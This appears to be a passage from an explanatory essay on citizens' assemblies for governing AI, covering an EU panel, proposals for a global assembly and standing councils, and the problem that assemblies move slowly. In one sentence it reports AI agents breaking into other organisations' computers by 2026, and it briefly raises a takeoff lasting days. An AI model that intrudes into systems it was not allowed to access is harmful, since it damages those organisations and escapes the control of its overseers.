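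Larger assemblies are possible. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly chosen people from all 27 EU countries took part in a three-month panel, with AI among its topics, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. A report by the campaign group Connected by Data, summarised by The Living Library, suggests options for involving people worldwide, including an independent global assembly and a series of local discussions in many countries. A global assembly could speak for people who have no AI industry and no vote in Washington or Beijing, but it couldn't force either government to follow its recommendations.

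The harder problem is time, because AI changes so quickly that an assembly can easily give a thoughtful answer to a question that is already out of date. The Swiss organisers published their report three months after the assembly met, which is quick for a public body. In 2024 the Maryland researchers were still introducing ChatGPT as something new, and by the summer of 2026 AI agents were breaking into other organisations' computers.

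A standing assembly of the kind the Edinburgh participants wanted would save the months it takes to find and brief people. Under Frazier's plan, the government centre could recall the council to consider amendments if new abilities made a constitution inadequate. The emergency limits that Xiyue proposes would be ready before officials needed them. These arrangements could work in a takeoff lasting months or years, but in one lasting days, only decisions the members had already made could help.
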